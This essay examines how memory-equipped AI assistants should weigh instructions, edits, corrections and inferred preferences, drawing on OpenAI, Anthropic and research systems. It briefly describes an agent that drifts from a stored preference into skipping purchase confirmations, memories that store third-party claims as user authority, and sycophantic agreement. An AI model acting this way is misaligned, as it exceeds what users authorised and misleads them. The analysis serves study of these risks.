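# How AI assistants should weigh instructions, corrections and inferred preferences when they adapt lastingly to a user

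## How an AI assistant comes to change its behaviour lastingly

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that writes text in response to the text it is given. On its own, the model keeps nothing from earlier conversations, so a user who explained on Monday how she likes her letters has to explain it again on Tuesday. Since 2024, companies have been adding ways for an assistant to use information from one conversation in the next. A durable adaptation is a change in behaviour that persists into later conversations or tasks.

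An assistant that misreads a user within one conversation gives her one bad draft, and she can say so, but a lasting misreading shapes every later draft, and she may never learn why. It therefore matters what an assistant should treat as a reason to change, and products have changed quickly in this respect. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, saved information only on a strong cue, such as a user's request to remember a trip to Singapore. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post from June 2026, describes its successor, a background process that reads across many conversations and decides what to keep, including "implicit preferences" that the user never put as a request. For example, someone who mentions living near San Francisco should get local suggestions. In OpenAI's own tests, reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, ChatGPT's rate of taking personal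 preferences into account rose from 31.4 to 71.3 percent.

### Where a lasting change can live

A lasting change can sit in an instruction file or settings page, in a memory store, or in the model's weights.

An instruction file is text that the user writes and the system gives to the model in later conversations. ChatGPT's version is a settings page for custom instructions. *Memory in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page, defines these as "direct guidance that you provide". Coding assistants use plain files, such as CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code and AGENTS.md for OpenAI's Codex. The user can read everything she wrote and undo a change by deleting a line. In a workplace, however, the company can install a CLAUDE.md that the usual exclusion setting does not affect. The text is also not binding. Anthropic's documentation warns that Claude treats these files as context rather than enforced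 configuration, and that it may pick arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions. A user who needs a guarantee has to write a hook, a small script that runs regardless of what the model decides.

A memory store is also text that the system places before the model, but the assistant writes it. How much the user can see depends on the product. Claude Code keeps its notes as plain files, one folder per project, and the user can open, edit or delete any of them. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, memory in its general assistant has consisted of individual entries in categories since July 2026. ChatGPT offers a summary, but OpenAI acknowledges that both the summary and the list of sources that sometimes appears under a reply may be incomplete. Undoing a mistake takes more work here. A memory that ChatGPT saved from a chat can remain after the user deletes the chat. If she selects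 "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT refers to the matter less often but keeps the original source. To remove something completely, she has to delete the saved memory, the chat where she first mentioned it, and every other copy, including those in files and connected apps.

The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds to any text. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models while a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Users can switch it off, and OpenAI does not by default train on content from business and education workspaces. A lesson that enters the weights this way can affect every user's assistant. The user who taught it cannot read or delete it there, because no line of text corresponds to it, and reversing it would take more training.

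Researchers have also tried storing an individual user's preferences as numbers. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists reward vectors and preference embeddings among the options. But the memory features above use text to present what an assistant has learned about its user, so the dispute over lasting adaptation is largely about what the assistant may write about that person and how it may use those notes later.

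### From conversation to stored memory

OpenAI documents the memory system of Codex, its coding agent, in unusual detail, so it is a good example to follow from end to end. According to OpenAI's user documentation, *Memories*, the feature is off by default and works in the background once someone turns it on.

When the user opens a new session, Codex looks for earlier conversations that have been idle long enough to count as finished. *Memories* (2026), the README file OpenAI's engineers wrote for the code, explains that Codex filters each conversation down to the parts that could matter and sends it to a model. The model returns a detailed raw memory and a short summary, or nothing if the conversation held nothing useful. Codex then redacts secrets and saves the result in a database as a candidate memory. According to a reading of the source code in *Memory (short-term / long-term / project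 / user)*, each candidate has a label that identifies the conversation, the folder the user was working in and the branch of the project. The label partly records where the memory came from, but it has no field for whether the user, the assistant or a document supplied the content.

The next step, consolidation, rewrites many conversations into a few short stored memories. Codex selects a limited number of candidates, preferring the most used and then the most recent, and skips any that have gone unused for too long. A separate AI agent with no network access merges the selected candidates into a handbook and writes a summary of it.

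This agent has a lot of discretion. In instructions that a user reposted as *Memory Writing Agent*, OpenAI tells it to favour whatever will spare the user from steering the assistant again. It should record repeated or clearly stable signals in the handbook, but not one-off impressions or the assistant's own proposals. Every block of entries must state its scope, meaning the tasks, projects or situations it applies to. The agent should also keep the user's wording where it can. OpenAI illustrates this with a bad entry, "the user prefers evidence-backed debugging", and a better one that quotes what the user typed and names the situation she typed it in.

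To retrieve what it has stored, Codex inserts the summary into the instructions of every new session. *The Memory Architecture Playbook* (2026), a practitioner's guide, puts the summary's length at 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. The handbook stays on disk, and the model searches it by keyword when the summary falls short, so a sentence there turns up only if a search term matches. Mistakes in the summary do the most damage because it reaches every task, relevant or not. *Claude Code Memory*, a set of practitioner's notes, reports that Anthropic's researchers make the same point about Claude Code, where a wrong note gets into every session.

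Codex never asks the user during this sequence whether she agrees. She can inspect the files later, although OpenAI advises against relying on hand edits as the main means of control. It also advises users to keep any rule that must always apply in AGENTS.md or other checked-in documents, and to treat memories as a "helpful local recall layer". So OpenAI gives less authority to what Codex has picked up than to what people have written down.

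### Four sources of evidence

An assistant with such a system can learn from several things. With an *explicit instruction*, a user tells the assistant directly what to do, now or from now on. A *direct edit* is a change she makes to the assistant's output, whether or not she gives a reason. With a *correction*, she says what the assistant did wrong and what it should have done, and this presumably counts for more when she has had to repeat it. An *inferred preference* is something the assistant concludes she wants, though she has not said so.

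Instructions, edits and corrections come from the user, but the assistant forms inferred preferences itself, either from those actions or from weaker evidence such as which option the user picked, how quickly she answered, or what she let pass. Xu and colleagues draw a similar line between explicit preferences, which users specify directly, and implicit ones, which a system infers from behaviour or context. They count corrections as explicit. They note that explicit signals tend to be informative but sparse, so designers often turn to implicit ones. An edit made without comment fits neither class well. It is deliberate and shows precisely what the user wants in the current document, but it leaves open what she would want in the next one.

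Designers handle these differences in various ways. *VISAGENT* (2026), which describes a voice assistant, separates preferences that users state as generally applicable from recurring choices that the system has inferred, and separates both from temporary task context. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a design for assistants with on-screen menus, only a stated constraint or desire counts as a preference; selecting an option does not. *MindMemOS* (2026) searches for corrections that users gave the agent during work, but keeps those that matter only to the current task out of durable storage. Claude Code files the user's corrections together with approaches she has confirmed, under the heading "feedback".

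### Evidence and authority

How strongly a signal shows what a user wants is a separate question from whether it authorises the assistant to act on it later without asking. If a user has approved the same supplier's invoice every month for two years, that is excellent evidence that she will approve the next one, but it is not permission to pay it. Conversely, a user who types "never use exclamation marks again" after a bad meeting may be giving poor evidence of her settled taste, but she has given an instruction, and the assistant is entitled to follow it until she takes it back.

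Memory makes the confusion worse because a stored sentence can look the same whatever its source. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) uses the example "The user lives in Seattle". The user may have said this, or a third party may have said it without her endorsement, and only her own statement could authorise a change to her profile. To address this, *SAFE-Mem* (2026) proposes labelling each stored claim with what it binds, the strongest kind of claim its source is entitled to establish, and whom that authority covers.

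*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes facts, which an agent reasons over as evidence, from preferences, which it applies as standing instructions. If that is right, an assistant that stores a guess about what the user wants as a preference has already turned it into an instruction. The survey describes how a liking for fast checkout can build up over many turns until the agent treats it as permission to skip confirming a purchase.

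An experiment in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) shows that current systems only partly separate the two questions. It compared conversations in which a user explicitly accepted an assistant's proposal, accepted it implicitly, or did not take it up. Averaged over four memory set-ups, the stored memories recorded the proposal as a general preference at a rate of 0.75 after explicit acceptance and 0.35 after implicit acceptance. One system, LangMem, barely distinguished implicit acceptance (0.79) from no uptake (0.77). On a later occasion, the agents went ahead without asking at a rate of 0.43 after explicit acceptance and 0.31 after either implicit acceptance or no uptake. The experiment did not score going ahead as right or wrong, because implicit acceptance may permit the activity at hand without setting up a lasting arrangement.

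For something as small as the layout of a page, good evidence of what a user wants may be all the authority an assistant needs. Nobody needs permission to guess that a reader would like shorter paragraphs, and if the guess is wrong, she can change a few lines. Much of the disagreement over lasting adaptation is about whether good evidence is enough in such cases, and which other cases it is enough for.

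### The case of the bullet points

Suppose a user has an assistant draft letters to her clients, and it puts the main points in bullets. One day she writes "no bullet points in this letter". Over the following weeks she deletes the bullets from several other drafts without giving a reason. The assistant writes later drafts in plain prose, and she accepts them without comment. It guesses that she dislikes lists everywhere. What, if anything, should it store?

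Her instruction is clear, but it covers only one letter. Her edits show the same pattern in other letters, but they have several possible explanations: she may dislike bullets, her firm may have a house style, or full sentences may suit those particular clients. Her silence about the drafts without bullets is weaker evidence still, because it shows only that she can tolerate them. Once the assistant stops using bullets, she has none to keep or delete, so it no longer gets the evidence that could prove its guess wrong.

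The assistant could store nothing. It could store "client letters: no bullet points", which goes slightly beyond what she said but is close to what she did. Or it could store "the user dislikes lists", but then she would get a paragraph when she later asked for a packing list. In something like the format OpenAI prescribes for Codex, the note would read, "when drafting client letters, the user asked 'no bullet points in this letter', so write in prose". Even this note applies a request about one letter to all client letters, but anyone who reads it can see that because it quotes her request.

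There are roughly four views on this case. Some people think explicit instructions should come first, so the assistant should do what she said, for the letter she said it about, and leave it to her to say more. Others regard edits and corrections as the best evidence, because they show what she does to a real draft, and would let the assistant keep a rule about client letters. A third group thinks assistants must learn from behaviour users never explain, since most people will never write down most of what they want. They would let the assistant act on the wider pattern and revise it as she reacts. A fourth group thinks inference alone should not create a lasting preference. They would let the assistant guess freely, but it would have to put the guess to her and store it only if she explicitly approves it.

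Which of them is right depends partly on three factual questions. Does memory preserve where a belief came from, so that a guess can still be recognised as one after consolidation? Are inferred preferences accurate, and do people want assistants to act on them? And does remembering a user make an assistant more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with her or flatter her when it should correct her?

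## The view that explicit instructions should come first

In the client letters example, people who hold this view think the assistant should store nothing until the user says she wants every letter without bullets. From then on it should leave bullets out, even if it has good reason to think she would be happier with them.

### Why an instruction is more than evidence

Suppose a woman tells her decorator to paint the hall green, and he is fairly sure from her other rooms that she would prefer blue. He can tell her so, but if she sticks to green he should paint it green, even if he is right about her tastes, because it is her hall and her decision.

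OpenAI argues along these lines in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the version of 29 October 2026, quotes a passage that warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email that she may well regret, the model can point that out, but OpenAI does not want it to treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made.

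Explicit instructions also have practical advantages, which matter more when a change will last. The user knows the instruction exists because she wrote it, and she can reread it, complain that the assistant has misapplied it, or take it back. If the assistant silently infers something about her, she may not know there is anything to dispute. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) applies this reasoning to factual matters. A user who wants the model to depart from its usual objectivity has to ask for it, which keeps the shift "transparent and legible".

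In *Claude's Constitution*, its January 2026 document on the character and conduct it wants for Claude, Anthropic mostly favours judgement over rules. But it accepts that clear rules make behaviour more predictable, violations easier to spot, and models harder to manipulate into behaving badly. A user's standing instructions are small-scale rules, so they presumably have the same merits, along with the main drawback Anthropic describes, which is that people who write rules often fail to anticipate every situation.

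### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI calls its procedure for choosing between instructions the chain of command. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec defines five levels of authority and lists some kinds of text that have no authority (OpenAI, 2025).

| Level | Where it comes from | What can displace it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | Nothing in a conversation |
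| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | Root rules and OpenAI's own system messages |
| Developer | Whoever builds a product on the model, plus some defaults in the Spec | Anything higher, or a later developer message |
| User | The person using the product, plus some defaults in the Spec | Anything higher, or a later user message; for the defaults, only an explicit instruction |
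| Guideline | The Spec's weakest defaults, such as those on tone | An explicit instruction, or an implicit cue from context or user history |
| No authority | The assistant's own messages, tool results, quoted text | Does not count as an instruction unless a higher level gives it authority |

To apply this, the model first collects everything that could be an instruction, from the Spec's own rules to the plain text of the user's messages. It then discards any instruction that conflicts with the wording or evident purpose of a higher-level one, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that looks like a mistake, such as a sentence with a missing "not". It follows the instructions that remain.

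*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, summarizes the rule for conflicts within a level as explicit over implicit, then later over earlier. The part about later instructions closely matches OpenAI's wording. The part about explicit ones is looser, because OpenAI uses the distinction mainly to decide what can override one of its own defaults. A user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. But OpenAI says that truthfulness and objectivity, which are user-level defaults, "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", so the model should relax them only when someone explicitly asks.

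Bullet points are a matter of style, so nothing in OpenAI's chain of command stops an assistant from dropping them because a user keeps deleting them, as long as it puts them back when she asks for a list. OpenAI therefore holds the view only in part. It requires explicit instructions where a silent change could mislead someone, but allows guesses where a mistake would at worst leave a letter badly formatted, which seems sensible.

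### Memory in the October 2026 version

In March 2026 OpenAI still described memory and custom instructions as product features outside the model behaviour that the Spec covers. The October version adds a subsection, "Consider context carefully". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as guidance on how memories, conversations and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. Mowshowitz, who compared the two versions, calls the hierarchy of authority "fundamentally unchanged".

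By his summary, the model should use what it knows about a user to adjust its work, but it should not overgeneralise, override the details of a request or give away private information. OpenAI has also removed most of its detailed rules on style. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), it did so because replies should suit the individual user, whose comments and context indicate what she likes. The model can infer her preferred style, but it should not infer that she wants a point of view from what she seems to want to hear, although she can ask for one.

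In one of OpenAI's examples, a user comparing job offers has previously mentioned that she values predictable hours. The model may use that if it makes the assumption clear and lets her correct it. In another, a user who once said he was a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should give him both sides' arguments, because he stated a political identity but did not ask for slanted coverage.

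In a third example, the model is ordering chicken pad thai for a user and finds an old order confirmation that mentions a severe peanut allergy. It should ask whether to add a note to the order. OpenAI counts both ignoring the email and adding the note without asking as mistakes. Mowshowitz finds the example odd, since pad thai normally comes with peanuts and someone with that allergy would be unlikely to order it without mentioning the allergy. His broader complaint is that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they give little help with difficult cases. He has a point, but this example does show fairly clearly the difference between having evidence and having the authority to act on it. The email is strong evidence of an allergy, but the assistant still lacks permission to pass a medical fact to a restaurant the user has never dealt with.

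It is harder to say what level of authority a stored memory has. The assistant wrote it, and the assistant's own messages have no authority, but it may record something the user said, and her messages do. OpenAI's position on this question for tool results may help. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the October 2025 update clarified that a model may sometimes treat tool results as having implicit authority when that fits what the user intends. By the same logic, a memory of the user saying "never use bullets in client letters" would have her authority, while "the user dislikes lists" would only be evidence of what she wants. To apply this, the assistant must be able to tell which kind of memory it is reading, and the label that Codex attaches to a candidate memory has no field for that.

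### One letter, four claims on it

Suppose the user's firm built the letter-drafting assistant, which makes the firm the developer. The firm requires a confidentiality notice at the foot of every letter. In January the user wrote in her settings that letters should fit on one page. Since then the assistant has concluded from her edits that she dislikes lists. Today she types, "Set out the fees as a list, take as much space as you need, and leave off the notice."

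The assistant keeps the notice because the firm's instruction outranks hers. It drops the one-page limit, at least for now, because she gave both instructions about length and today's is the later one. It presents the fees as a list because she asked for one, and a guess about her taste cannot override a detail of her request. It can still follow that guess in the other paragraphs and write them as prose, because she hasn't said how to format them and an assistant may infer formatting from implicit cues.

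The assistant now knows how to write this letter, but not whether the one-page limit applies to the next one. It probably does, since she was talking about a single letter, but "take as much space as you need" could also be her way of dropping a rule she has grown tired of. The principle of "later over earlier" settles which instruction to follow today. Even an assistant that puts explicit instructions first still has to interpret what she said to decide how long that instruction stays in force.

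### How products put written instructions first

OpenAI's cookbook, a collection of worked examples for developers, applies a similar order to an agent with long-term memory. The user's latest input comes first, then overrides for the current session, then global defaults. If the global default is prose but the user has asked for lists in this session, the agent writes lists unless her latest message says otherwise. The agent also takes memory notes only from what the user explicitly says in her messages, so it stores no guesses. This is stricter than the chain of command, which limits the effect of guesses once they are stored. The rules of Qwen-Audio-Agent, another assistant, also rank explicit preferences above inferred ones.

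The strict approach has an obvious drawback, because the agent learns nothing from a user who edits its drafts without comment. It protects against invented preferences, but the agent can still get the scope of a real one wrong. A user who says "use lists" during a session has given an explicit instruction, and a note of it would meet the cookbook's standard. If the agent then saves the note as a global default, it applies her instruction more widely than she stated, even though it has inferred nothing from her behaviour.

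OpenAI also puts written instructions first when it advises users to keep Codex's binding rules in checked-in documents and not to rely on memories for them. A checked-in file is stored with the project's code in a system that records every change. Anyone on the team can see who added a rule and when, object to it before it takes effect, and restore the old version if it causes trouble. Nobody reviews Codex's memories in this way before Codex begins to use them.

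Users have to write explicit rules themselves, and most people are not software engineers with a review process. Someone who wants better letters to her clients may never open a settings page. Models also sometimes fail to apply rules they have been given. When OpenAI measured compliance with the Spec as a whole, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Such a broad test gives little indication of how often a model would break one particular user's rule, but it does show that OpenAI's models do not always follow even OpenAI's own instructions.

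### Anthropic's broader idea of helpfulness

Anthropic, by contrast, does not define helpfulness as "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". Its constitution lists several things Claude should attend to when someone gives it a task, and four of them are directly relevant to standing instructions.

Anthropic defines *immediate desires* as what a person wants from "this particular interaction", and asks Claude to interpret them neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want its content changed. By this definition, an immediate desire applies only to the current conversation, so Claude should have a positive reason before it treats "no bullet points" as a rule for later ones. Even a rule that the user clearly meant to last must be interpreted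 with the same care. Replacing the bullets in a user's letter with numbered lines would take "no bullet points" too literally, and rewriting the whole letter as a flowing narrative would take it too liberally.

*Final goals* are the deeper objectives behind a request. Anthropic's example is a user who asks Claude to fix one bug. She presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention any other bugs it notices, but need not fix them. The same restraint makes sense when a standing instruction has begun to defeat its purpose. If a user banned bullet points to make her letters read more warmly, and the ban now makes a fourteen-item fee schedule unreadable, the assistant should follow the ban and point out the problem rather than drop the ban on its own initiative.

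*Background desiderata* are the hardest problem for the view that an assistant should wait for instructions. They are standards a response should meet even though users have not stated them and might not think to mention them if asked about their goals. For example, a programmer expects Claude to stay in the language she is already using, but it would not occur to her to say so. An assistant that acted only on what users say would miss this expectation, and inviting her to say more would not help much.

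Respect for users' autonomy brings Anthropic back towards putting explicit instructions first. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to do it her way. Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what she "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Anthropic also ranks the parties Claude takes instructions from, generally giving itself the most trust, then the businesses that build on Claude, then users. But it says this is not a strict hierarchy, and businesses cannot override some user entitlements.

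OpenAI and Anthropic would probably want much the same behaviour in everyday cases. OpenAI asks its models to consider the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also asks them to use judgement where instructions do not address a situation. The companies differ more on standing instructions that fit the current task badly. Under OpenAI's chain of command, such an instruction applies until something overrides it, such as a higher instruction, a later one, or a sign that it was a mistake. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude would weigh the instruction together with the user's goals and unstated standards, and respect for the user's decisions would be a strong reason to follow it. Anthropic's approach works better for carelessly written rules, while OpenAI's makes it easier for users to predict what their rules will do.

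### Hard cases

An assistant can mistake a one-off instruction for a standing one. "No bullet points in this letter" clearly applies to one letter, but people often don't say how far an instruction extends. If the user had typed only "no bullet points", she could have meant this letter, all letters or everything the assistant writes for her. OpenAI tells models to lean towards assuming that earlier context in a conversation still matters. This is reasonable within a conversation because the user can see what she said a few minutes ago. If an assistant applied the same assumption across months, it would treat passing remarks as standing instructions.

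People who put instructions first can reply that an instruction should lapse at the end of the task unless the user says something like "always" or "from now on". The mistakes this rule causes are easier to fix than the ones it prevents. A user who wanted bullet points gone for good will notice when they return and can repeat herself, but if the assistant treats a passing remark as permanent, she may notice only that her letters have got worse. Repeating instructions is still a burden, and people buy assistants with memory largely to avoid it.

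A user might type, "These letters all sound like a lawyer wrote them." Her complaint contains no instruction, and it is not quite a correction because she has not said what the assistant should have written. On the view that explicit instructions should come first, it authorises the assistant to rewrite only the letter in front of her. If the assistant also stored "avoid legal language", it might weeks later take the word "indemnify" out of a letter that needed it.

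The objection to this view is that people normally tell each other what they want by complaining. An employee who heard the same complaint three times and changed nothing, because nobody had given him an order, would not keep his job for long. The best reply is that a good employee would ask, "Do you want all the letters less formal, or just this one?" The answer to that one question turns the complaint into an instruction. But OpenAI warns that agents carrying out tasks could teach people to approve everything automatically if they ask them to confirm trivial actions, and an assistant that asked about every complaint would run the same risk.

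**An old instruction that no longer fits.** A user who is learning to program writes, "Explain every line of code." Two years later she is a professional, and the assistant still explains every line. The rule that later instructions override earlier ones does not help, because she has never given a later one. She can find the old instruction and delete it, if she remembers that it exists. OpenAI asks models to consider the time between messages when they judge whether earlier context still applies. That advice concerns a single conversation, but it makes at least as much sense for a two-year-old instruction. The assistant could tell her that it is explaining each line because of her old instruction, and ask whether she still wants that. She would then decide, and the assistant would not have to guess that she had outgrown it.

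Sometimes a later request is the kind the earlier instruction was meant to prevent. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new Spec in which a user has told ChatGPT to stop him ordering sweets on impulse. If he then asks for a chocolate lava cake, the model should check with him, and order it if he confirms the exception. If he asks for cupcakes for his child's class, it should order them without asking, because that isn't an impulse purchase.

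Mowshowitz accepts this as a workable rule but thinks there should be a way to "tie yourself to the mast", as Odysseus did, with an instruction that is considerably harder to override later. This objection is awkward for anyone who argues from the user's authority, because both instructions come from the user. OpenAI would have the assistant follow the man's present request for cake. That is probably the safer default, since an assistant that refused its user's present wishes in favour of past ones could do a lot of harm if it misread either. But someone who deliberately asks for an overnight delay on dessert orders is also exercising his authority, and it is hard to see why a product should not offer that option.

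A user might write in her settings, "Always agree with me. I get enough criticism at work." This is an explicit instruction, meant to last, about how her own assistant speaks to her. Objectivity is a user-level default, so the instruction should be able to relax it. But OpenAI also commits to never letting personalisation in its own consumer products override a principle above the guideline level, and objectivity is above that level. The two provisions conflict here because her instruction is also a form of personalisation. In a root-level section, OpenAI adds that the assistant should not say yes to everything "like a sycophant", and may push back politely while respecting the user's final decision.

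Anthropic gives a clearer answer. The company treats honesty as part of ethics, which generally takes priority over helpfulness, and sycophancy as a failure to care for the user's wellbeing. Claude could be gentle with her but should not endorse something false.

A defender of the first view can reach nearly the same result by asking what the user has authority over. She can decide how much unsolicited criticism she hears and in what tone, so if she wants only praise for a poem, the assistant can give it. She can't decide whether a contract has the wrong completion date, and if it does, the assistant should tell her before she signs. Even when an instruction to praise her work is legitimate, she can no longer learn much from the praise. But because she gave the instruction herself, she can discount the praise accordingly. She would have no reason to do so if the assistant had inferred that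 she likes agreement and acted on that without telling her.

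## The view that edits and corrections are the best evidence

People who hold this view think the assistant should learn from the bullets the user deleted as well as from what she wrote about one letter. They think it should adopt a lasting rule about client letters by the third deletion, even if she never states one.

### Why a change to a real draft counts for so much

Most people could not fully describe how they like their letters written. If you ask a solicitor what she wants from a draft, she will probably say "clear and professional", which rules out almost nothing. But if you show her a draft that opens with "I hope this email finds you well", she may strike the line out at once. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that users may not list all their preferences or even be aware of them, and that some preferences depend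 on the situation in ways that are hard to describe.

An edit also shows how much of something the user wants. "Be concise" could mean almost any length, but a user who cuts a 300-word draft to 120 words has shown roughly what she means by it.

Editing also takes effort, which she makes because she needs the letter. Misra and colleagues contrast this with the usual way of collecting preferences, in which paid annotators choose between answers they will never use. Someone who spends four minutes rewriting a paragraph presumably cares how it reads. A paragraph she leaves alone is weaker evidence that she is satisfied with it, because she may leave a fault in place when fixing it would take longer than it is worth.

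The view is most persuasive when a user's edits don't match her instructions. Suppose she has written "keep my emails short" in her settings, but she adds two friendly sentences to every email the assistant drafts. An assistant that only followed the instruction would keep leaving those sentences out. Her edits suggest that by "short" she meant something like "short, after a proper greeting". It seems right for the assistant to learn from the edits, as long as it uses them to interpret her instruction and doesn't treat them as cancelling it.

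### PRELUDE and CIPHER

Much of the research on learning from edits starts from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). In its framework, PRELUDE, the user supplies a task, such as an article to summarise. The assistant puts its guess about her preference into words and uses it to write a draft, which she then edits. PRELUDE measures how much she changed by the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens (words or pieces of words) that turn the draft into her final version. The assistant aims to keep the total distance as low as possible over many tasks.

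CIPHER is their method for making the guess. For each new task, it finds up to five of the most similar past tasks and uses a language model to merge the preferences it inferred for those into one description. If the user then changes little or nothing in the resulting draft, CIPHER stores that description with the new task. If her changes exceed a set threshold, it uses the model to infer which preference would best explain them and stores that instead. The inferred preferences are written as text, so the user can read and change them.

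Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER over 200 rounds of summarising documents and 200 of writing emails from notes. GPT-4 played the user and had a different hidden preference for each kind of document. It wanted bullet points for Wikipedia pages, for example, and playful stories for young children when the source was a news article. The assistant did not know which kind of document it had. These were the total edit costs:

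| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One general preference, inferred from early edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One general preference, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Access to the true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by 31 percent on summaries and 73 percent on emails, but the second and third rows matter more for lasting adaptation. On summaries, an assistant that learned a single preference and applied it to everything did worse than one that learned nothing. Gao and colleagues suggest that a draft based on a wrong preference ends up further from what the user wants than a draft based on none. An assistant that stores "the user dislikes lists" after a few client letters takes the same risk.

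The experiment makes the problem easier than it is in practice, because in PRELUDE a single hidden preference drives all the user's edits to a document. Seven human evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the best rival method's in 73.3 percent of them. Three other people edited summaries, but they followed preferences the researchers had given them. The results therefore show that an assistant can partly recover a single preference when one drives the edits, but not how often that is true of real people's edits.

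### What later work changed

Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, found several weaknesses in PRELUDE. Some of its hidden preferences overlapped, since four of the five for summaries were for something short, brief or concise. Others described what language models tend to do anyway. Edit distance was also noisy, varying substantially between drafts written to the same preference. It is a poor guide to an edit's importance too, because deleting "not" from a contract changes about one token, while turning a list into a paragraph can change dozens.

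PROSE adds two steps to CIPHER's method. First, after inferring a preference, it writes a new draft, compares the draft with the user's text and revises its description of the preference. It repeats this until the description stops changing, the texts match or it reaches a limit. Second, it splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", checks each part against several earlier samples of the user's writing and drops any that the samples don't support. This second step seems a sensible precaution for any assistant that might read too much into one document. PROSE outperformed CIPHER by 33 percent.

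However, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also stopped using edits. They found that the assistant's draft unduly influenced what the simulated user wrote, so in their benchmark the user writes her own version from scratch. This is a difficulty for the view, because an edited letter shows what a user would accept after starting from the assistant's words, which may not be what she would have written herself. But few people will write their own version of every letter to help their assistant learn, so edits are likely to remain the best evidence an assistant can get in practice.

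Misra and colleagues, two of whom had worked on PRELUDE, later studied how to train a model's weights on edits. They note that an edit provides three training signals: the final text is an example to imitate, the final text is better than the draft, and the amount of editing is a quantity to reduce. Imitation works badly if users only partly fix a draft, because the model then learns to produce half-fixed drafts. They therefore train a separate model on each signal, plus one that combines the first two, and use edits made after deployment to choose among the models. This did better than relying on any one signal. The drawback is that users cannot read what the model has learned, as they can with CIPHER's descriptions.

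### How far a correction should reach

The case of the bullet points shows how much repeated edits can establish. To use illustrative numbers, suppose that before seeing any edits, the assistant gives a probability of 0.2 to the user disliking bullets everywhere, 0.3 to her disliking them only in client letters, and 0.5 to her having no preference. If either of the first two explanations is true, the chance that she deletes bullets from a client letter is 0.8. If she has no preference, the chance is 0.1, since she might still delete them for some passing reason.

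Under Bayes' rule, the assistant multiplies the probability of each explanation by the chance of what happened if that explanation were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After one deletion the products are 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Dividing each by their total, 0.45, gives the second row of this table.

| Evidence so far | Dislikes bullets everywhere | Dislikes them in client letters only | No preference |
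|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| One deletion in a client letter | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Three deletions in client letters | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.002 |
| Three in client letters, then one in an internal memo | 0.84 | 0.16 | under 0.001 |

Three deletions almost rule out accident, but they don't show how widely the preference applies. The first two explanations predict a deletion in a client letter equally well, so the odds between them would stay at two to three even after a hundred letters.

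A single internal memo changes this. If she dislikes bullets everywhere, the chance that she deletes them from the memo is 0.8, compared with 0.1 under either of the other explanations. One deletion therefore raises the probability of a general dislike from 0.40 to 0.84. If she had left the bullets in, it would have fallen to about 0.13.

This supports the narrower rule, which people who hold this view want to store. After three deletions, two explanations remain likely, with a combined probability of 0.998. "Client letters: no bullet points" is correct under both, while "the user dislikes lists" is correct under only one, which has a probability of 0.40. The narrower rule also keeps bullets in her memos, so she can still delete them and show that the rule should be wider.

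A few words from the user can show more about how widely a preference applies than any number of deletions in the same kind of document. If she had typed "I can't stand bullet points", the assistant would have had strong evidence of a general dislike straight away, and "this client hates bullet points" would have been equally strong evidence against one. An edit shows exactly what she wants in one place, but a correction with a reason is better evidence of where else she wants it.

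### What systems save from corrections

*MindMemOS* sorts corrections by how long they should last. "No bullet points in this letter" would be *task-temporary*, and the system does not store such corrections as new memories. It stores a *scenario-specific* correction with the conditions under which it applies, and a *long-term* correction as a fact or preference for future conversations generally. A task-temporary correction can still change an existing memory. If the assistant had stored "the user dislikes lists" and the user complained that she had meant only one letter, the system could correct or delete the entry.

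These categories are useful, but it can be hard to tell which one a correction belongs to. If the user says where her correction applies, the assistant can follow that. If she only says "not like this", the assistant has about as little evidence as it does after one deletion.

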